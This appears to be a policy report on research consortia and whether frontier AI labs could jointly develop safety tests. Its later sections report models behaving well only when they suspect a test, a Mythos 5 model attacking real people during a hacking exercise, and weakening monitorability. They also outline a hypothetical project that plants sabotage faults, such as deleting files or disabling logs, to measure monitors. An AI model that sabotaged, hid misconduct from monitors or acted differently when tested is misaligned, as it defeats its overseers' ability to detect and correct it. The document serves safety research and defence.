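The other reason is that a private assurance method is worth little until an assessor accepts it. If several companies use the same method, assessors get to know its weaknesses and need less persuading each time. A company loses this advantage if it keeps its method secret, but it can keep its network secret without a comparable loss. Nagel expects that future vehicles will have little chance of getting an operating permit unless the industry can assure their AI functions, so every supplier has an interest in a method that authorities recognise.

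Suppliers have a further motive. According to Nagel, public projects let Valeo work with the relevant carmakers and other suppliers, and align its research with market needs. The carmakers are Valeo's customers, so it can learn what evidence they will ask for before it designs a product.

### Evidence from many consortia

Case studies cannot separate a consortium's effect from everything else that happened to its members. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* uses data on about 145 Japanese consortia that started between 1980 and 1992 with government involvement. It compares each member's patent count in the technologies its consortium targeted, before, during and after the project, with the counts of similar companies that had not joined.

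The comparison matters because governments tend to pick companies that already do good research, often in fields where everybody is patenting more. Simple estimates showed large gains for members, but the gain was only about 5 per cent in the strictest comparison, which also allowed for lasting differences between companies.

Branstetter and Sakakibara then asked which consortia did best. To measure the potential for spillovers, they compared members' patents across fields. If one company has 30 patents in optics and 40 in software, and another has 40 and 30, their similarity is

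(30 × 40 + 40 × 30) / (50 × 50) = 0.96,

where 50 is the square root of 30² + 40². Two companies with no field in common would score 0. They measured product rivalry by the share of a company's markets in which it meets the other members.

| Feature of the consortium | Associated change in members' patents | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Technological similarity higher by 0.2 | About 24% more | Holds in the strictest test |
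| Product rivalry higher by 0.2 | About 9% fewer | Could be chance in the strictest test |
| Research half a point more basic, on a five-point scale | About a third more | Based on a smaller survey sample |

Larger budgets made little difference, which Branstetter and Sakakibara take as a sign that a consortium's design matters more than its money. But they mostly had to assume that members split each budget equally, and a real effect could have gone undetected with such rough figures.

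KI Absicherung scores well on one of these measures because its suppliers worked on similar technology, but badly on another because they sold similar products. SEMATECH's members were also rivals, and estimates of its effect on their research spending vary too widely to settle the matter.

The Japanese data also suggest that companies withheld discoveries. Patents from many of the consortia had to go to the consortium itself, and members' own patents rose most after the projects had officially ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies delayed patenting useful discoveries so that they could keep them. Members may also have needed time to develop what they had learned. In interviews, companies said they often ran a parallel programme of their own when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising.

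Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* reviews evidence from a larger set of 237 consortia between 1959 and 1992. Taking part in one more project a year raised a company's patents per unit of research spending by 4 to 8 per cent. A study of American consortia found similar benefits. In 398 responses to a survey by Sakakibara, Japanese research managers described the benefits as modest and mostly intangible, such as trained researchers. The managers did not consider consortia critical to their competitive position.

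According to Sakakibara, members with diverse knowledge spent more on research, while Branstetter and Sakakibara found that members with similar technology produced more patents. These results can both be true, since one concerns spending and the other patents, but they imply conflicting choices about whom to invite.

Patents are also a poor measure of assurance research. A consortium that persuades an authority to accept a test may produce no patents, and a failed test, such as Valeo's test of the autoencoder, would add nothing to a patent count. The Japanese evidence makes it plausible that consortia help, but the 5 per cent figure cannot be applied to safety methods.

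### Would the companies have done the work anyway?

Critics of public funding argue that large companies use grants for research they had already planned. The best test of this claim compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups are nearly alike, so later differences are probably due to the money.

Bajgar and Srholec (2023), in *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?*, applied this test to a Czech programme in which a company typically led the project and a research organisation was its partner. Companies with fewer than 250 employees spent more on research, including more of their own money. Larger companies replaced their own money with public money during the project. A later article on the programme, *Crowding in or crowding out?* (2025), estimates that smaller companies did about 2.3 units of additional research for each unit of subsidy.

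Other evidence suggests caution about subsidizing large companies. Ugur (2021) found no significant effect of subsidies on larger and older firms or on those closer to the research frontier. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, which combines the results of many studies, finds that a dollar of public support leads to about 7.5 cents of additional private research spending.

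Grants can still decide whether a particular project happens. In *Can grants to consortia spur innovation and science-industry collaboration?*, Bruhn and McKenzie found that a grant to a Polish consortium of companies and scientists raised the chance of completing the proposed project by almost 60 percentage points. Most of these projects would not have found money elsewhere. The commercial effect was small at first. McKenzie reports that the resulting products made up only about 1 per cent of the companies' sales.

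An American consortium on printed circuit boards included AT&T, IBM and Texas Instruments. Link (2001), in *Enhanced R&D Efficiency in an ATP-funded Joint Venture*, asked its members which of their 62 research tasks they would have started without the public grant. They named about half, and said that most of those would have started at least a year later. They estimated that cooperation had saved at least $35.5 million on the tasks they would have done anyway, more than the $31.85 million cost of the whole project. The members had a reason to praise the grant when they made these estimates. Most of them were not direct competitors, which Link thinks made sharing easier.

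The critics are probably right that the KI Absicherung grant did little to increase total research spending. Volkswagen and Bosch would have researched the safety of neural networks without it, because they needed that research for their products. But they would have had much less reason to run each other's code, specify common data or publish with competitors. The grant is easier to defend as a payment for sharing than as a way to increase research, so the public should judge it by what became available to others. By that standard, the difficulty of obtaining KI Absicherung's dataset is a more serious failing than the funding of research its members would have done anyway.

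### Does consensus favour weak methods?

If every member has to agree, the least demanding one can block stricter standards. Suppose five carmakers discuss how many pedestrians per 1,000 a detector may miss, and the strictest limits they would accept are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. They can agree only on a limit of 8 or higher, even if four of them could meet a stricter one.

Several cases fit this concern, because the participants reached agreement by leaving out something difficult. The aviation committee left out the two most critical levels, ISO/PAS 8800 sets no acceptable miss rate, and AVSI's members avoided implementation details. There were also good technical reasons for these omissions, so bargaining is only part of the explanation.

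The concern applies less to experiments, because members do not vote on a result. Valeo could report that Bosch's autoencoder had failed without getting every partner to accept a lower standard. The seven kidney markers had to perform well in animal studies, and two regulators then decided what the evidence justified. A consortium can also agree on how to measure a miss rate and let an authority set the limit. The carmaker that would accept only 8 has less reason to block a measurement than a limit, though it may still oppose a measurement that makes its product look bad.

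This division of labour needs an authority that can set limits, because a strong test procedure with a weak threshold still lets a poor system pass.

### What remains when the money ends

In the Czech programme, the effects on large companies' research largely faded after the projects ended, while smaller companies kept spending more on theirs. The effects of the Japanese consortia look more lasting, since members' patents rose again after most projects had finished. Participating companies can therefore retain knowledge after a grant ends.

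KI Absicherung probably left its members with this kind of knowledge. Besides its product plans, Valeo wanted to apply what it had learned to AIthena, an EU project on trustworthy and explainable AI, and to keep organising its workshop on safe AI for driving. These plans can go ahead without the consortium, but they do little for companies that were never members.

Shared results are harder to sustain because no single member earns enough from them to pay for their upkeep. Someone has to repair the software, host the datasets and answer questions about their licences. Confiance.ai dealt with this by creating an association whose members split the costs, and SEMATECH's members took over the whole budget. Both had companies that expected to keep using the results.

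A result can also last because a permanent institution adopts it. The drug regulators' acceptance of the seven kidney markers, for example, doesn't depend on the consortium's budget. An authority that accepted an AI method would still need money and test data to recheck it as networks change.

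## Whether the model would work for frontier AI labs

KI Absicherung's partners had a test object that nobody planned to sell, a task with clear limits, three years to complete it, and a ministry that paid almost half the cost. Frontier labs meet few of these conditions. Most of the conditions have workable substitutes, but the substitutes narrow what a joint project could study.

### A shared test object

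The car companies could share SSD and DeepLabV3+ because both were already well known in the field. A frontier lab's best model is its product, and a rival with a copy of the weights (the numbers that training produces) could run the model without paying to develop it. A consortium would therefore probably start with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

Open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, at the level of Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average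 lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out unreleased models, so the gap to what the labs are working on is larger.

A three-month lag hardly matters for most research on methods, since KI Absicherung's detectors only had to represent the state of the art reasonably well. Open weights also help with testing, because researchers can look inside the model, retrain it to contain a known fault, and return to exactly the same version a year later. Users of a closed model cannot count on getting the same version again. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer may change it without notice.

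The larger problem is that each company trains its models differently, so a method that works on Kimi may fail on Claude. The two may be more alike than they look. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by "distilling" Claude Fable, which means training on its outputs. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own architecture, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). Even if Kratsios is right, distillation copies abilities more reliably than the safeguards a consortium would want to study. American labs might also refuse to build a joint project on a Chinese model. Ergo would be easier to agree on, although it is almost twice as far behind.

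Closed models could come in later, under supervision.

| Test object | What partners can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Inspect it, retrain it, plant faults, keep one version | Its training differs from that of the labs' products |
| Closed model through its public interface | Send prompts and read answers, as OpenAI did with Claude in 2025 | Nobody outside sees the internal values, and the version may change |
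| Closed model under a government institute's supervision | Run agreed tests, possibly before release | The lab can refuse or limit access |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests leading models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A consortium could develop its methods on an open model, then ask such an institute to run the same tests on each lab's newest model. The weights would stay with the lab, and other members would see only the figures all members had agreed to share.

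### What replaces the operational design domain

Engineers can limit a claim about a pedestrian detector to dry city streets in daylight. A chatbot's users may ask about subjects as different as tax law, poetry and viruses, so its developer cannot write down the conditions in which it is meant to work. Lee and colleagues add that engineers specify a conventional system before they build it, whereas developers find out what a general-purpose model can do after training it.

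Since 2024 researchers have mostly got round this by limiting the danger instead of the conditions. The developer no longer has to argue that the model is safe in general, only that it will not cause one particular kind of harm. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out several ways of arguing this in 2024, and the following have attracted the most work:

| Argument | Claim about, say, a serious cyberattack | What would undermine it |
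|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not carry one out, even if it tried | The model hides its ability, or somebody gives it better tools |
| Control | Monitors and restrictions would stop it in time | The model learns to get past the monitors |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it would not try | The model behaves better in tests than in use |

The inability argument is the most fully developed. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for it in 2024, which Lee and colleagues count among the main advances. With an invented threat, it might run like this:

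1. Describe a threat, for instance a criminal with little training who breaks into a hospital's network.
2. List the help this person would need from the model, such as finding a weakness and writing the code to exploit it.
3. Design test tasks at least as easy as the real ones.
4. Give the model good tools, many attempts and expert prompts.
5. If it still fails, conclude that it could not help enough in a real attack.

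If a model fails an easy version of a task, it will presumably fail the hard one, so testing on easy tasks makes it safer to conclude that the model lacks the ability. But this argument stops working as models improve. Anthropic gave a preview version of its model Mythos only to selected partners because it was so good at cyberattacks, and no developer can argue that a model like that is incapable of them. The limited release partly serves the purpose of an operational design domain, since the developer can at least specify who will use the model and for what.

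Another difficulty is that for many tasks, nobody knows the right answer. Lee and colleagues address this in a case study of an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Experts disagree about which bid is best, so the developer cannot measure an error rate and instead argues that the system does no worse than the existing process. This argument is sensible for tenders but less useful for a danger such as large-scale sabotage by AI agents, which has no human baseline for comparison.

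Each of these arguments covers one danger, one version of a model and one way of deploying it. That scope is enough for a joint project, which can choose a danger to work on, as KI Absicherung chose pedestrian detection. But the arguments can't show that a model is safe overall, because they can't cover dangers that nobody has identified.

### Sixty-five months and eighty-four days

ISO published its specification on AI in road vehicles 65 months after KI Absicherung began. Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 came out about 84 days after Claude Fable 5. At that pace, one lab would release about 13 new models during a 36-month project and about 23 in 65 months. Several labs together release models even faster. 佘 lists four releases in September and October 2026: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

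If a consortium spent three years establishing how one model behaves, that model would be obsolete by the time the work was finished. Procedures stay useful longer than results, so the partners should aim for a test that somebody can rerun within days of each release. They would then also learn how quickly a method becomes less effective. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of an agent's forbidden actions with one model, 90 per cent with its successor and 84 per cent with the next. The trend is more useful to a lab than any single figure because it suggests that the monitor will need replacing within the year.

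Valeo tested Bosch's autoencoder 12 to 18 months into the project. A consortium of AI labs would need its first negative results within about six months, which is realistic only if it starts with an existing model and existing test tasks. Late data delayed three German projects in a row, and a similar delay here would leave the consortium's work several generations of models behind.

### Models that recognise a test

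Language models can recognise that they may be under test, whereas a pedestrian detector processes an image the same way on a test track as on a public road. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as more aware of their situation than its other recent models, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

Such awareness could make most of the runs in a large test unusable as evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases. But if the model wrote in, say, 900 of those runs that it suspected a test, a cautious tester might count only the other 100, which would show only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. That higher limit still assumes that the 100 runs resemble real use and that the model did not suspect a test in any of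 them without writing it down.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema cites an analysis in which Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal values and checked whether they were connected to something the model did. The awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that says "this may be a test" and then does the task properly is much less worrying than one that behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested.

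Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but bad behaviour still counts as evidence. In July 2026 a model in one of AISI's hacking exercises attacked real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model, Mythos 5, often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe nothing is real.

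The usual response to a suspected attack or sabotage attempt is to use a monitor, often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Monitoring is also becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

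An AI consortium therefore can't expect its tests to last as long as the kidney markers have, but the problem is a good one to share because every lab needs to know how far its tests reflect real behaviour and no lab sells that knowledge. The partners could run each task in two versions, one that looks artificial and one built from records of real work, and compare how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the artificial cases and 4 per cent of the realistic ones, other tests that look artificial probably understate the danger too.

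### What public money would buy

KI Absicherung's entire budget was 41 million euros, a small expense for the largest labs. A grant covering part of their researchers' salaries would probably achieve little, since the larger companies in the Czech programme used the grant to replace their own money.

Public money would do more good elsewhere, such as paying for a neutral host to hold the test material and run the comparisons, so that no lab assesses its own work. It could also pay for universities and small developers to take part, and for the tests to continue after the project ends. An authority that helps fund a project can ask to take part in it and tell the developers early what evidence it would accept. Britain already funds outside research through programmes such as AISI's Alignment Project.

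A duty to publish is harder to secure through funding. BMWK can offer partners a higher rate of funding if they spread their results widely, but a lab that doesn't need the grant can decline it and keep its results private. Governments could instead make publication a condition of other things labs want, such as clarity about competition law and official recognition of a test.

Labs might also doubt a government's neutrality. The American government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable for 18 days in 2026, according to Just Security. A lab that shows an unreleased model to a public body may worry that the results will lead to restrictions. The contract would have to state who sees which results and what they may do with them, although no contract could bind a government that saw a serious danger.

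### What competition law allows

Competition law can prohibit agreements between rivals, but both the United States and the European Union give joint research some protection. A 2023 EU regulation, in force until mid-2035, exempts research agreements from the general ban on agreements that restrict competition. If the partners compete with each other, the automatic exemption applies only if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25 per cent when they sign. All partners must have full access to the final results, and they may not fix prices or limit what each of them sells.

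The leading labs would almost certainly exceed 25 per cent of any market defined as chatbots or frontier models. That would not make their research illegal, but they would have to assess for themselves whether the agreement complies with competition law. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that joint research far removed from a product rarely restricts competition. A shared method for measuring monitors should qualify as such research, but an agreement on when to release models would not.

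The main American law is the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. It has two main effects:

- Courts must weigh a joint research project's benefits against its harm to competition and may not treat it as illegal in itself.
- If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who later wins a case against them can recover only the actual damage. The usual penalty is three times that, so a loss of $100 million would cost the partners $100 million and not $300 million.

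The partners can still be sued, and a court can award actual damages or order them to stop the project. The law also does not protect agreements to divide a market, or exchanges of information on prices, costs or sales that the research does not require.

Just Security argues that the 1984 law does little to help labs, because they need to exchange information quickly, often without a formal contract. Uncertainty increased in late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The uncertainty seems to have affected the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

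That is good evidence about urgent exchanges but much weaker about consortia. A consortium has a written contract by definition, so it can notify the agencies and receive the protection. It could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. This takes months, which Just Security considers too slow for an emergency, but the delay would matter far less before a two-year project. Competition law therefore explains the gaps in the labs' information exchange better than the absence of joint research.

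### The bill of July 2026

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill in both houses of Congress to give AI companies firmer protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, loss of the ability to monitor or switch off an AI system, and AI that improves itself in ways that lead to such dangers.

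| | Exchanging information and assistance | Jointly delaying or limiting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Test data, software, staff, findings about a weakness | Two labs both wait three months before a release |
| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required beforehand, with the risk and the scope of the restriction |
| Burden of proof | The companies must prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | The same |
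| If the action makes the listed risks worse | The government can ask a court to stop it | The same |

The bill does not permit companies to use information sharing as a cover for fixing prices, dividing markets, organising boycotts or exchanging price and cost data. It resembles a 2015 cybersecurity law, which followed a 2014 statement by the agencies that had not reassured companies enough. An earlier version, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission as well.

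Joint work on monitors would fairly clearly qualify under the bill, which lists "testing" and "evaluating" among its purposes. The word "exclusive" could cause trouble, because no more than an insubstantial part of the work may serve another purpose, and a better monitor also makes an agent easier to sell. Research on invented facts or bias would mostly fall outside the bill's six risks. The bill also doesn't require publication, which a public funder would want.

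The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* from Senator Schiff's office (2026) argues that legal uncertainty discourages joint threat assessment, testing and safeguards. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article, advised the sponsors and supports the bill, so its account of why the bill is needed is not impartial. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

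Most competition experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many would welcome guidance or quick review letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name the experts, but their reasons are substantial. One pointed to a history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected the argument. The Chamber had asked specifically about slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities, so the answers are weak evidence about joint testing.

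Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, suggests either amending existing laws to protect safety work or copying the cybersecurity exemption. For a research consortium, a review letter would probably be enough. The case for a new law rests on urgent exchanges and coordinated delays, which carry different risks from joint research.

### Proposals for joint research

In 2019, well before the present labs dominated the field, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield recommended that AI companies collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, as one of several ways to stop competition from eroding safety. They argued that cooperation depends on trust, because each company will avoid competing at the expense of safety only if it expects the others to do the same.

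The proposal closest to KI Absicherung came in 2023 from Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues. Their "AI Safety Project" would be a large international laboratory, with CERN as one model, where researchers would have computing power and access to the labs' most advanced models. They identified two serious difficulties. The project could draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they can influence real systems, and the labs might refuse access for security reasons. A consortium of the German type partly avoids the first difficulty because its members' staff stay with their employers, but the labs might still refuse access.

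Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked in 2025 which safety research even rival countries could do together. They favoured methods for verifying facts about AI systems, and shared protocols, because these need not reveal much about how to build a powerful model. KI Absicherung's partners also found it easiest to agree on shared definitions and procedures.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, and that OpenAI called for international technical standards nine days later. OpenAI's proposal would need tests of the kind a consortium could develop. Pacing releases is a separate matter, and a research project that took it on would face the legal problems that pacing raises.

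### Would joint research do harm?

A consortium could spread dangerous capabilities, because safety research usually advances more than safety. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them both less harmful and much more useful. A joint project could pass such advances to weaker labs, and a published description of what a monitor misses could help an attacker. The partners can reduce these risks by working on topics such as how to measure monitors, which does little to make a model more capable. They could also publish the scores while keeping the test tasks private, as MLCommons and SecureBio do. Publishing everything would still give attackers some help, so the partners would have to share some results only with members and authorities for a time.

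The charge that cooperation protects incumbents has more support now. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. If three labs agree not to release anything for six months, customers wait and prices stay high, whatever the labs' motive. The harm in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model also came when firms agreed on how much to sell.

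Joint research can still favour the companies that design the test. A lab could push for tasks that its own monitor handles well, or for a procedure too expensive for small companies. SEMATECH's minimum fee and its early rule against selling new machines to outsiders show how a consortium can favour some companies without agreeing on prices. A consortium should therefore charge small members little or nothing, release its procedure to everyone at the same time, and keep the cost of one full test low enough for a start-up to afford.

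Some critics fear that a consortium would replace regulation, because labs could point to it whenever a legislature proposed binding rules. The American government has passed few rules that a consortium could replace. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11, including one on transparency, incident reports and outside audits, had reached the House floor by mid-September. A voluntary project might make this delay easier to accept. But it could also support regulation, because a law that requires an audit needs a test that auditors can apply. The assessors in safe.trAIn had to judge thresholds that nobody had justified. The risk of replacing regulation is smallest if the consortium lets a public authority set the thresholds.

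### A possible project: measuring monitors

Monitors for AI agents would be a suitable first topic for a consortium. Every lab that sells agents needs monitors, their failures matter to the public, and a lab can share a method for testing them without sharing its model. The following plan is hypothetical, and its figures are illustrative.

The members would be at least three large labs, two smaller developers, two university groups, a testing company and AISI, which would act as host. NIST's AI centre would have a seat but no veto. The contract would run for 24 months. Large labs would pay their own costs, and public money would fund the host, the universities and the smaller developers. The members would notify the American agencies, ask for a review letter, and exclude prices, release dates and training plans from all meetings.

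For the first test object, the partners would retrain a version of Ergo to misbehave in known ways, such as deleting another team's files or switching off a log. Because they chose the faults, they could count how many a monitor misses.

1. In the first three months, the partners agree on a list of forbidden actions and a common format for recording what an agent does.
2. By month six, the host has recorded 10,000 ordinary tasks and 500 tasks with sabotage. It keeps half of each secret until the final comparison.
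3. Members submit monitors. The host sets each one to raise an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary tasks, then counts how many of the sabotaged ones it catches.
4. From month nine, each lab runs the same tasks on its newest closed model, with the host's staff present. Nobody has planted faults in this model, so the lab instructs it to attempt the sabotage.
5. The host repeats the tests whenever a member releases a major model.

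If a monitor catches 225 of the 250 secret cases, its catch rate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. False alarms matter as much as the catch rate. Suppose a lab's agents carry out a million tasks a day, of which 100 involve sabotage. If the monitor catches 90 of these and also flags about 10,000 harmless tasks, only about one alarm in 112 will be real. The partners should therefore repeat the comparison with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, at which some monitors will catch far fewer cases.

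Instructed sabotage may also differ from what a model would do on its own, and the model will often detect that it is in a test. This is a smaller problem for testing a monitor than for most evaluations, because the test measures whether the monitor notices the action, whatever led to it. But sabotage is harder to catch when the model tries to hide it, so the instructions should tell the model to do so.

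The rules on negative results need to be in the contract, because no lab will want to add them after its monitor has failed:

- The host registers every test before it starts, with the measure that will decide the outcome.
- It publishes the score of every monitor within 90 days, whether good or bad, with the name of the developer.
- The developer may comment and ask for one further test. Bosch's autoencoder might have benefited from such a rule.
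- A member may delay the details of how an agent escaped detection for up to a year, but not the fact that it did.
- Results on closed models go to the lab first, which has 60 days to respond before the host publishes them.

Labs would probably resist the last rule most, since it concerns products they sell. A fallback would be to publish the range across all the closed models without naming them. Customers would learn less, but researchers would still find out whether results from Ergo carry over.

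The partners should offer a draft of the procedure to NIST and AISI by month 12, when the first closed-model results are in, rather than wait for a final report. After revision, it could go to ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI as a technical specification, or to the labs' planned standards authority if that exists by then. The document would prescribe how to measure a monitor and leave the required catch rate to whoever authorises a given use, much as drug regulators accept a marker for a stated purpose. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms can have a weaker monitor than one that administers a hospital's computers. About a tenth of the public money should be reserved for two years of committee work after the project ends, with priority for universities and small developers.

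The plan depends most on testing closed models. If the labs refused, the partners would still have a procedure and results for Ergo, but no evidence that either applies to the agents most people use.
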